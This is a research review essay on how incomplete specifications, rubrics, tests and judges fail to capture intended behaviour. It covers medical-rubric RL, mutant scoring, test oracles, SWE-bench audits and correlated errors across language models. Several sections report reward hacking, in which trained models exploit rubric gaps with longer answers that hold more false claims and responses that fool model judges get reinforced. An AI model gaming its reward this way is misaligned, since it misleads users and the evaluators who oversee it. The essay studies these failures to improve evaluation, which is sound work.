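
Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the model for including things but did little to penalise it for bad additions. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that require the response to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

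During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations. They did not change the weights to see whether quality would recover, and they trained each configuration only once.

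They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the weight is on things to avoid. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. On 33 per cent of prompts, the trained model won when judged by the rubric but lost when judged without it, compared with 70 per cent before. This fits their explanation, but it isn't a clean test because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases.

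Even when it judged without a rubric, the panel was instructed to rate five qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with these instructions, so the results are good evidence that the rubrics had gaps. But the instructions are themselves a short specification, and the 78.4 per cent measures how often the original model did better by it.

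Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth, and acknowledge that its members may make the same mistakes as the verifiers. If all the models rated dangerous advice as sound, neither way of judging would penalise the trained model for it.

### Repairing the rubrics

Later work tested whether developers could fix the rubrics. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with several rewards. They then had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model's responses with the original model's, using the instructions Mahmoud's panel had used when judging without a rubric.

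| Reward | Wins against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added: nothing unnecessary, nothing false | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added throughout training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK, their own method | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Increasing the weight on criteria about what to avoid, which is close to the experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues had not run, helped very little. The imbalance in the weights was therefore probably not the whole problem. If a rubric contains only a few such criteria, giving them more weight doesn't make them cover more kinds of error.

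FORK changes how the reward treats everything the model writes. It splits a response into sentences and calculates precision P, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. Recall R is the standard rubric score. In its simplest form, the reward is

2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria on the rubric, and sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it. Padding and repetition therefore lower the reward even if no criterion mentions them.

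FORK still relies on the rubric to decide what is necessary, which can make an omission from the rubric more harmful. Suppose six of a response's ten sentences are correct and necessary, and the response meets half of the rubric by weight, for a reward of 0.55. The model then adds a correct warning about a drug interaction that the rubric's author forgot. If nothing else changes, precision falls from 6/10 to 6/11 and the reward falls to 0.52. The standard reward would have ignored the warning, while FORK trains the model to leave it out.

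The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's prompt. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different prompt, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0 to 84.8 per cent, while that of a FORK variant using criteria written before training rose from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent. Both versions beat the original model under the second prompt, but an evaluator judging which of their rewards was more complete would reach opposite conclusions under the two prompts.

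In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the effect of the opposite omission in a reward. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards that covered different aspects of a long answer. They measured grounding, the share of answers in which the judges found no unsupported sentence, and coverage, the score for including the points on a rubric.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage |
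|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 |

A model that loses reward for unsupported claims, but not for omissions, learns to write less. Combining the rewards improved on the original model in both respects. But in a separate test of creative writing, the model trained on the rubric alone won 37.6 per cent of comparisons with a fixed competitor, against 29.2 per cent for the model trained on the combination. For a user who wanted fiction, the rubric might not have needed a penalty for unsupported claims.

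### What judges miss

The limit of 1 per cent after 300 acceptances assumes that the judge recognises every bad output. If the judge recognises a proportion s of them, 300 acceptances show only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent divided by s. For a judge who catches half of the bad outputs, the limit is about 2 per cent.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, measured how often two model judges notice missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving any general remarks in place. Of the responses each judge had credited when intact, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent after the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric requires the response to ask where a patient lives, because the schedule of check-ups after a stent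 operation varies by region. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it full credit.

Some of GPT-5.5's deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they were. If the figures are right, GPT-4o-mini detected only 18 per cent of the deletions. If a judge detected bad outputs at this rate, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.5 per cent after 300 acceptances.

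Fan and Yoon's remedy limits the credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. During training they also rewrite vague criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". They accept a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a set of reference verdicts and preserves the rubric's original meaning. The remedy makes the judge apply the rubric more faithfully, but it isn't designed to add a requirement that the rubric's author never thought of.

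Human judges take shortcuts too. In the TiCoder study, one of the programmers who missed the correct program hadn't run any of the suggestions, and two others had started from a first guess and tested only a few. Tiredness would also make judges less careful over a long series of verdicts. If a judge catches every bad output among the first 100 but only half of those among the next 200, her 300 acceptances provide about as much evidence as 200 careful ones, and the limit rises to 1.5 per cent.

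Judges also wrongly reject good outputs. If a judge rejects 2 per cent of them, 300 good outputs will produce about six rejections, none of which proves a gap in the specification. The author has to examine a rejected output herself before the evaluator can treat it as proof.

The problem is worse when the judge's approval is the reward. A bad response that persuades the judge gets the same reward as a good one, so training can make such responses more common, as it did when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The proportion s is then likely to be lowest among the responses the system favours. An evaluator who measured s on ordinary responses would overestimate how many bad ones the judge can catch.

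Some harms don't appear in the output. The help-desk program may delete a customer's records and still send a polite, accurate and helpful reply. Other harms appear only across many outputs. A small discount may be reasonable in any one reply but ruin the firm if the program offers it to every customer. A manager who sees one reply at a time cannot detect either problem, so s is 0 for these harms. Even if she accepted 3 million replies in a row, the program could have deleted the records of every customer who received one.

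## Can tests and deliberately wrong answers replace the intention?

A person's verdicts on outputs are slow to collect and become less reliable as she tires. Software researchers often replace these verdicts with two sets of outputs prepared in advance, one known to be right, which a good specification should accept, and one known to be wrong, which it should reject. They usually make the wrong outputs by altering right ones, and call the results mutants.

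Lahiri builds two scores from these collections. A specification is sound relative to a set of tests if it accepts the right output in every test. Its completeness is the share of mutants it rejects. Both scores apply to checkable specifications such as postconditions, and an engineer can compute them before anyone has written the program.

### A specification that experts called strong

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It requires that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element occur in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

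Take the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], for which the right output is [2,3]. The specification accepts this output, so it is sound on this test. Here is how it handles five mutants:

| Mutant | Fault | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,3,4] | 4 is not in the first list | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | 2 occurs twice | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1,2] | 1 is not in the second list | Rejects | Rejects |
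| [2] | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | 2 and 3 are missing | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification scores 3/5. It doesn't require the shared elements to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri's correction requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The corrected version keeps the ban on repeats and scores 5/5.

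An evaluator who never thought of leaving elements out might have used only the first three mutants, and the original specification would have scored 3/3. Choosing mutants at random would not reliably expose the gap either. The numbers 1 to 4 can form 85 different lists of up to three elements, and one of these, [2,3], is the right answer. The original specification rejects 80 of the other 84, or 95 per cent, because most wrong answers contain a repeat or a number that the two lists don't share. The only wrong answers it accepts are [], [2], [3] and [3,2], but because it accepts [], a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

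The list [3,2] contains the right elements in a different order, and the corrected specification accepts it. If the author wanted the original order, [3,2] is a sixth mutant and the corrected specification scores 5/6. If she didn't care about order, [3,2] is another right output and the score stays at 5/5. An evaluator who wrongly counted it as a mutant might try to fix the specification by adding a requirement that rules out outputs the author would have accepted.

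Even so, this kind of testing finds errors that people miss. Across all the specifications the experts had labelled, automated scoring found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications caused by copying errors. Lahiri considers completeness harder to measure than soundness, partly because mutants should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

### Where the right and wrong answers come from

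Several research groups have built large collections of such examples in different ways. For *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) began with 2,494 programming problems written in ordinary language. They generated inputs with language models and used an official online judge to identify the valid inputs and produce the correct outputs. To get wrong outputs, they had three language models attempt each problem, ran the resulting programs and kept every output that differed from the judge's, an average of 67.8 per problem.

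They also used 500 larger tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each task includes the software before and after the developers' repair. A good specification should accept the repaired version's behaviour and reject the unrepaired version's.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates specifications for programs that already exist. A language model proposes inputs, the researchers run the program to get its outputs, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. Generating 58,256 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in language model fees.

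*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) also runs an existing program, but alters its outputs by fixed rules. It changes a whole number by 1 or 2, or replaces it with 0. Verification software then tries to prove that the specification accepts the altered output, or that it rejects it. If the software can prove neither, the case is left out of the score.

*KBSPEC* (Wang and Sun, 2026) scores a specification by altering the program's code, not its output, and calculating the share of altered programs that no longer pass verification against the specification.

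| Project | Right behaviour comes from | Wrong behaviour comes from | The score is relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, single functions | The online judge | Faulty programs by language models | The judge's answers and those models' mistakes |
| Chen and colleagues, whole projects | The repaired software | The unrepaired software | The developers' repair and the available tests |
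| Huang and colleagues | The existing program | A language model's suggestions | The program and the suggested mistakes |
| Misu and colleagues | The existing program | Fixed changes to its outputs | The program and the rules for changing outputs |
| Wang and Sun | The existing program | Small changes to its code | The program, the changes and the verifier's abilities |

### One specification, several scores

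The choice of mutants can greatly change the score of the same specification. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list [3,1,4,1,5], the right output is 5. The paper's mutants for this list are 14, 100 and 3, and the specification rejects only 3, for a score of 1/3. The rules Misu and colleagues use would instead produce 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0. The specification would reject 3, 4 and 0, for a score of 3/5.

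Huang and colleagues add a fourth mutant, which returns 99 as the largest number in an empty list. The weak specification has no requirement for empty lists, so it accepts this mutant, which lowers the specification's score to 1/4. Requiring the result to be one of the numbers in the list would fix the first gap but not the one for empty lists.

They recognise that a high score may mean either that the specification is good or that the mutants missed its weaknesses. So they ask another language model to look for wrong answers that the specification might still accept, and build more mutants from its suggestions until it finds nothing more to add. This makes the test harder, but the score still doesn't reflect a weakness that the second model also misses.

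The measured completeness also depends on how an evaluator combines the results. Chen and colleagues asked 15 language models to write specifications from the problem descriptions. Under their strict rule, which counts a specification as complete only if it rejects every wrong example, 59.7 per cent of GPT-5-mini's specifications for single functions were complete. When the researchers averaged the share of wrong examples rejected, the same model scored 95.5 per cent. The average is a reasonable guide to how often a specification will catch mistakes like those in the collection. The strict figure is more relevant for a system that searches for the highest-scoring output, because one gap may be enough to let a wrong output through.

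Specifications also had to accept every right example. GPT-5-mini did best overall on single functions, where 47.0 per cent of its specifications accepted every right example and rejected every wrong one. On whole projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 20.2 per cent. Many of the project specifications rejected far too much. GPT-5's were complete in 58.6 per cent of cases but accepted all the right behaviour in only 18.8 per cent.

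Whole projects also offer little variety in wrong behaviour, because each task has only one unrepaired version and an average of 3.1 tests that trigger the reported problem. In one task, a mathematics library raised an error when asked to solve n·cos(n) − 3·sin(n) = 0, instead of returning a description of the solutions. The paper prints a specification that a language model wrote for this task. It requires the proper kind of answer for that exact equation but accepts the same error for any other equation. If the tests used only the reported equation, they could not distinguish this specification from one that covered all such equations.

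Scores that depend on verification add another complication. Wang and Sun compared their method with an earlier one, SpecGen, using GPT-5.2 on 699 Java programs.

| Method | Specifications that pass verification | Completeness among those that pass | Completeness over all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGen | 41.63% | 64.04% | 26.66% |
| KBSpec | 73.96% | 52.06% | 38.51% |

In the last column, every program without a verifiable specification scores 0. SpecGen is ahead on one measure of completeness and KBSpec on the other. Wang and Sun prefer the measure that covers all programs, since a method can score well on the other by succeeding only on easy programs. Their choice makes sense for comparing methods, but an engineer who already has a verified specification needs to know how good that specification is, which neither average measures.

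Misu and colleagues object to altering the program's code at all. They tested the approach on 33 altered versions of a short program that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. An empty specification, which accepts any output, scored 0.09 because the verifier failed for reasons unrelated to the specification. An exact specification scored only 0.94 because two of the altered versions behaved like the original. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the apparent detections occurred because a specification ruled out the altered program's behaviour. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated verification failures.

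Yet on those 55 specifications, the score based on altered code had a rank correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of completeness, compared with 0.45 for Misu and colleagues' own score. The altered-code score may therefore put specifications in roughly the right order, even though its absolute values are hard to interpret.

Their own method gives separate scores for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Of 14,934 specifications that had passed verification, only 35.6 per cent reached at least 0.75 on both. When two doctoral students judged whether 100 of the specifications were adequate, the method agreed with their joint verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements involved specifications that excluded valid inputs, a fault that Misu and colleagues measure with a separate score.

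### Training a model to reject wrong answers

Huang and colleagues use the share of mutants rejected as part of the reward for training language models. Each specification scores up to 1 point: 0.05 if the model produces usable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program satisfies the specification, and up to 0.50 for rejecting mutants. A specification that fails verification gets no points for rejecting mutants.

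This reward can reveal gaps that a comparison with an existing specification misses. In one example, a program searches a list for an item and reports whether it found it. The benchmark's reference specification requires only that the item is in the list if the program reports success, so a program that always reported failure would satisfy it. The reference rejects two of the eight mutants. One model was trained to write specifications at least as strong as the reference. Its specification rejected five mutants and received full credit, so rejecting more would not have raised its reward. The model that Huang and colleagues trained with mutants wrote a specification that rejected all eight.

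On a benchmark of 232 programs not used in training, the share of mutants rejected by the specifications of Huang and colleagues' largest model rose from 18.15 to 24.30 per cent. They then trained a smaller model with and without the reward for verification. With the reward, its specifications rejected 22.24 per cent of mutants, and 4.42 per cent of the specifications passed verification. Without it, the specifications rejected 29.42 per cent of mutants, but the share that passed verification fell below the 1.72 per cent measured before this training began.

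The higher completeness score was therefore not an improvement. In the extreme case, a specification that rejects every output also rejects every mutant and gets a perfect completeness score. It would fail Lahiri's soundness test because it also rejects the right outputs, so the two scores are useful only together.

Verification alone can also be misleading. Misu and colleagues examined Houdini, an older tool that proposes many requirements and removes those that the verifier disproves. Its specifications passed verification for 94.2 per cent of the programs in one benchmark. But of the verified specifications that placed any requirement on the output, 90.7 per cent had input conditions that excluded every valid input. These specifications passed because they never applied, like the self-contradictory requirements that Zowghi and Gervasi guarded against.

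Misu and colleagues also gave their scores to coding agents as feedback. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of 120 programs that had a verified specification scoring at least 0.75 on both measures rose from 60 to 75 per cent. With Anthropic's Claude Code, it rose from 52 to 62 per cent, although fewer specifications passed verification. The agents had not seen the test cases behind these figures, so they had not simply memorised the answers. But the test cases came from the same programs and the same rules for altering outputs as the feedback did. The gains therefore show that the agents described the programs' behaviour better, not that the programs did what their users wanted.

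### The test oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle to decide whether an output is right, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as oracles, and classifies each oracle by what someone would cite to defend its verdict.

Their running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Suppose a programmer forgets the exception and the function returns "true" for 1900. Whether a test catches the mistake depends on the oracle's source of authority:

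| Source of authority | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|
| The current program or its existing tests | No, if they contain the same mistake |
| A written specification | Only if it includes the exception |
| A separate program for the same task | Only if that program is right about 1900 |
| An earlier version of the program | Only if the mistake is new |
| A language model's own knowledge | Only if the model applies the rule correctly |
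| Criteria that a person supplies | Only if the person remembers the exception |
| General signs of failure, such as a crash | No |

Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a verdict's authority limits how far anyone should trust it, though this is a conceptual claim that they did not measure. The phrase "LLM as a judge" is therefore too vague, since the model might be applying a written requirement, a person's criteria or its own guess. Just over half of the studies used oracles that need no specification, which are easier to apply but leave less to appeal to when someone disputes a verdict. Researchers more often evaluated an oracle by its resemblance to a known one than by whether it caught faults they had planted.

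An oracle based on the current program can detect later changes, but it accepts any mistake already in the program. The scores used by Huang, Misu, Wang and their colleagues have this limitation because they treat an existing program's behaviour as correct. Huang and colleagues state that their measure of completeness is relative to the program and does not recover an intention missing from the code. This suits their purpose of describing existing programs accurately.

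Writing ⟦S⟧ for the set of behaviours that a specification allows and ⟦P⟧ for the set that the program can produce, they define the two properties as

soundness: ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧

completeness: ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧

A specification is thus complete if it allows only what the program can do. Completeness relative to the intention would require ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦I⟧, where ⟦I⟧ is the set of behaviours the author would accept. The two definitions classify every specification the same way only if the program's behaviours are exactly those the author would accept.

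The usual program for removing duplicates turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4], but one user wanted [1,3,4]. Under Huang and colleagues' scoring, [1,2,3,4] would be the right output and [1,3,4] would be a valid mutant. A specification that described the program exactly could earn the full 1 point. Postconditions that express what the user wanted would fail verification and earn at most 0.20 because they disagree with the program, even though the user would want to change the program.

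Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their correct outputs from an independent judge. But a judge's answers can depend on choices that are not in the written problem. The hidden solution to the MBPP problem, for example, accepted exactly two sequences of letters. A specification that followed the written instruction and allowed three would fail a test based on that solution, although a reader could reasonably defend it.

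### When the tests are the specification

Benchmarks for coding systems often use tests as the specification. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. These tests can accept bad repairs or reject good ones.

Earlier work found that SWE-bench's tests cover too little, so Chen and colleagues added tests from UTBoost, a project that identifies tasks with too few tests and uses a language model to write more. Additional tests can close gaps, but they can also introduce requirements nobody asked for.

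OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because the tests were flawed. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500.

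The figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because the audit sampled problems that models often failed, not a random selection. Such a sample is likely to include problems whose tests reject correct repairs, but it will probably leave out those whose tests accept bad repairs, because models seem to solve them. The audit is therefore good evidence that many tests were too strict, but an auditor would have to examine repairs that passed to estimate how many were too lenient.

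Calling a rejected repair "correct" also requires some standard other than the tests. The written task could serve as that standard, but it may be incomplete too. Suppose the task is to make an error message clearer, and the test accepts only one exact wording. An auditor who compares the two would reasonably call the test too strict. But the project's maintainer may have wanted that wording because other software searches for it, and forgotten to mention this in the task. The auditor has found a mismatch between the test and the task, but only the maintainer can say which of them matches what she wanted.

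## Does agreement among independent readers show that a specification is complete?

An evaluator who cannot ask a specification's author what was intended can still give the text to several programmers or language models working independently and compare what they produce. If they all build the same thing, it seems that none of them had to guess. The comparison is cheap when language models do the reading.

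Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, define the property that such a comparison tries to measure. A program conforms to a specification if it follows all the rules. The specification determines a decision if every conforming program makes that decision in the same way, and its determinacy is

det(S) = |Det(S)| / |Δ|,

where Δ is the set of relevant decisions and Det(S) is the set that the specification determines. A determinacy of 1 is compatible with a useless specification. When the author of Meyer's axioms for points on a line typed a minus sign in place of the plus, every conforming program moved every point the same wrong way.

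Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers without a true reward look for clusters of similar reward models. They expect larger clusters to be more likely to be correct if the models come from different techniques or data, "since multiple methods arrived at a similar result". They add that if researchers could verify one model in a cluster by inspection, the regret bound would give some guarantee about its neighbours, though that bound is often very loose.

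### One instruction and five programs

Suppose that the help-desk firm writes the instruction "when a customer leaves, delete the customer's records". Five programmers work from it separately.

| Decision | What the five programs do | What the firm wants | Pairs of programs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff notes count as records? | Three delete the notes, two keep them | Delete them | 4 of 10 |
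| What happens to unpaid invoices? | All five delete them | Keep them | 10 of 10 |
| Which file goes first? | Each uses a different order | No preference | 0 of 10 |

The programs' disagreement over staff notes shows an ambiguity the firm needs to resolve. The firm forgot about unpaid invoices, and all five programs delete them, so comparing the programs doesn't reveal the problem. The programs disagree most about the order of deletion, which doesn't matter to the firm.

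On average, 47 per cent of the pairs agree. If the firm adds a rule that fixes the order of deletion, the average rises to 80 per cent, although the firm gains nothing it cares about. If it instead adds a rule that protects unpaid invoices, it saves money, but the average stays at 47 per cent.

If one of the five readers had been an accountant, they might have kept the invoices and so exposed the omission. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of completeness when the readers have more in common.

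### What independence contributes

Suppose that two methods each have a 70 per cent chance of learning the right reward function. If they err independently and there are ten equally likely errors, both are right 49 per cent of the time and make the same error 0.9 per cent of the time. When their results match, they therefore have a 98 per cent chance of being right. With only one possible error, that chance is 84 per cent. If both methods learned from the same human judgements, and every error comes from those judgements, their results always match, and the chance stays at 70 per cent. Capture–recapture depended on the same kind of independence between two teams' lists.

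In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that their errors will be independent, and a vote decides each output. Some engineers also proposed to test software by treating an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as both ideas assume. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the outputs with those of another program they trusted.

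The programs were very reliable individually. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

One shared fault came from forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

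Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the trusted one, might share a fault their tests could not detect, though they thought this very unlikely. If the specification's author had forgotten a launch condition, all 28 would be much more likely to lack it.

### Do language models make independent mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, even when a smaller one could contain them. Ron and colleagues classify this as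 a programming error and attribute only a smaller group of faults, in comparing angles, to ambiguous wording. Their analysis therefore doesn't support the claim in their introduction that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of these groups, 68 per cent never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 tests because at least two members were wrong at once. An evaluator who compared all 48 programs would have seen disagreement on every one of these tests, since 27 of the programs never failed. A large panel can therefore expose a mistake that most of its members avoid.

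Shared mistakes also occur when the task is clear. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, each with a precise description and one correct behaviour. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 failures. On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula gives.

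Part of that excess would arise because some tests are harder than others, but an evaluator who trusts agreement is misled either way. Using different models reduced the overlap, while changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and only 24 per cent when the same model had written all five.

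Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. A tempting wrong option would attract even unrelated readers, so 33 per cent is a low estimate of how often independent models would agree. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, including models from different companies, so choosing more accurate models does not make the readers more independent. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The panel of model judges in the rubric study may have had the same weakness.

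A majority can also outvote a reader who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not show which model to believe.

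A rough calculation shows how few independent opinions a panel may contain. If n readers make errors of similar size, with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their answers is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5. Events that nobody could have foreseen may explain part of the models' correlation, and forecasting is a different task from reading a specification. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't count three models as three independent readers without checking.

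### A control group without the specification

Readers may also agree because they would have made the same choices without the specification. Grynets and colleagues measured how often this happens with a specification for converting Oracle database code to PostgreSQL, another database system. The specification's 18 documents contain rules on matters such as data types and error handling. The same language models converted the same 75 pieces of code with and without the relevant documents.

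The researchers compared the models' decisions and loaded each result into a fresh PostgreSQL database. For a separate set of 20 programs, they also compared the converted code's data with that of a live Oracle database at 42 points, which they call probes.

| Measure | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Loads without errors, two models | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Loads without errors, three models | 60.0% | 88.0% |
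| Agreement, two models | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Agreement, three models | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Probes with correct data | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The three models' agreement was 83.8 per cent when they had read the specification and almost as high when they hadn't, because they already shared conventions for this kind of work. On error codes, for instance, they agreed every time in both conditions. The 83.8 per cent alone therefore doesn't show that the specification settled most decisions.

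The specification made the code much more likely to load, an improvement that the agreement figures did not reflect. It did not increase the number of correct probes. Among the failed probes, those with wrong data fell from 11 to 7, and those with missing database objects rose from 2 to 6.

Small changes in agreement mean little in this experiment, because language models give different answers from one run to the next. When Grynets and colleagues repeated the comparison three times on 25 of the pieces, the specification's measured effect on agreement varied between runs by a median of 14.4 percentage points across the types of decision. They estimate that it would vary by about 8 points for all 75 pieces. The 0.7-point rise in agreement is therefore no evidence of an improvement, but the experiment could also have missed a real gain of several points. The 25-point rise in the share of code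 that loads is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

Agreement and usefulness sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the two models received only some of the relevant documents, their agreement fell from 83.2 to 72.6 per cent, yet the share of code that loaded rose from 72.0 to 87.5 per cent. After another change to the specification, the models disagreed less often, which the researchers recorded as a success. But the models agreed more because both ignored the changed rule more often. The researchers later found that compliance with it had fallen from 57 to 50 per cent for one model and from 20 to 3 per cent for the other.

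Some disagreements were as harmless as the order of deletion. For about 20 of the 75 pieces, the models chose different data types only for temporary variables they had invented themselves.

This is a single preprint about one task, using a specification written for a fictional case and models that already knew the usual solutions. Readers who know less about databases, or whose specification asks for something unusual, might agree far less without instructions and gain more from them. The 83 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Tests on those tasks still need a control, because this case shows that readers can agree on most decisions without having read the document meant to settle them.

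Even a large gain in agreement over the control would show only that the specification had influenced its readers. If the help-desk firm mistakenly wrote "delete unpaid invoices immediately", programmers who would otherwise have disagreed about invoices might all delete them.

### Using disagreement to find gaps

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that they are right, because they share training data and defaults, and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs a closer look. In a code-conversion project it describes, one faulty translation had already passed as correct. The team found the fault only when they tried a second model to save money and the two models' versions behaved differently.

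Grynets and colleagues had a similar experience in a pilot study, where three models and a conventional conversion tool worked on three sample databases. Differences between the outputs led the researchers to twelve gaps in the specification. Three gaps that reviewers had not noticed had produced code that PostgreSQL rejected, such as a link between two columns with incompatible number types. Each of the three caused an error in only one model's output, so a panel without that model could have missed it. Each error disappeared after the researchers changed one rule.

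*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), which deals with rules for exchanging messages between systems, explains that such gaps are hard to find by reading because a missing rule leaves no suspicious word in the text. Someone notices the gap only by considering a particular message arriving in a particular state. The paper counts a gap as important only if different ways of filling it lead to observably different behaviour. This test removes many trivial findings, but not all of them. For example, the order in which the five programs delete files is observable, but the firm wouldn't care about it.

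The largest search of this kind, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, concerns the written guidelines that AI companies use to shape their models' behaviour. The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. One request was for a short text promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these ratings.

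They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec. Three models judged whether each answer complied, and an answer failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
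| Requests with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

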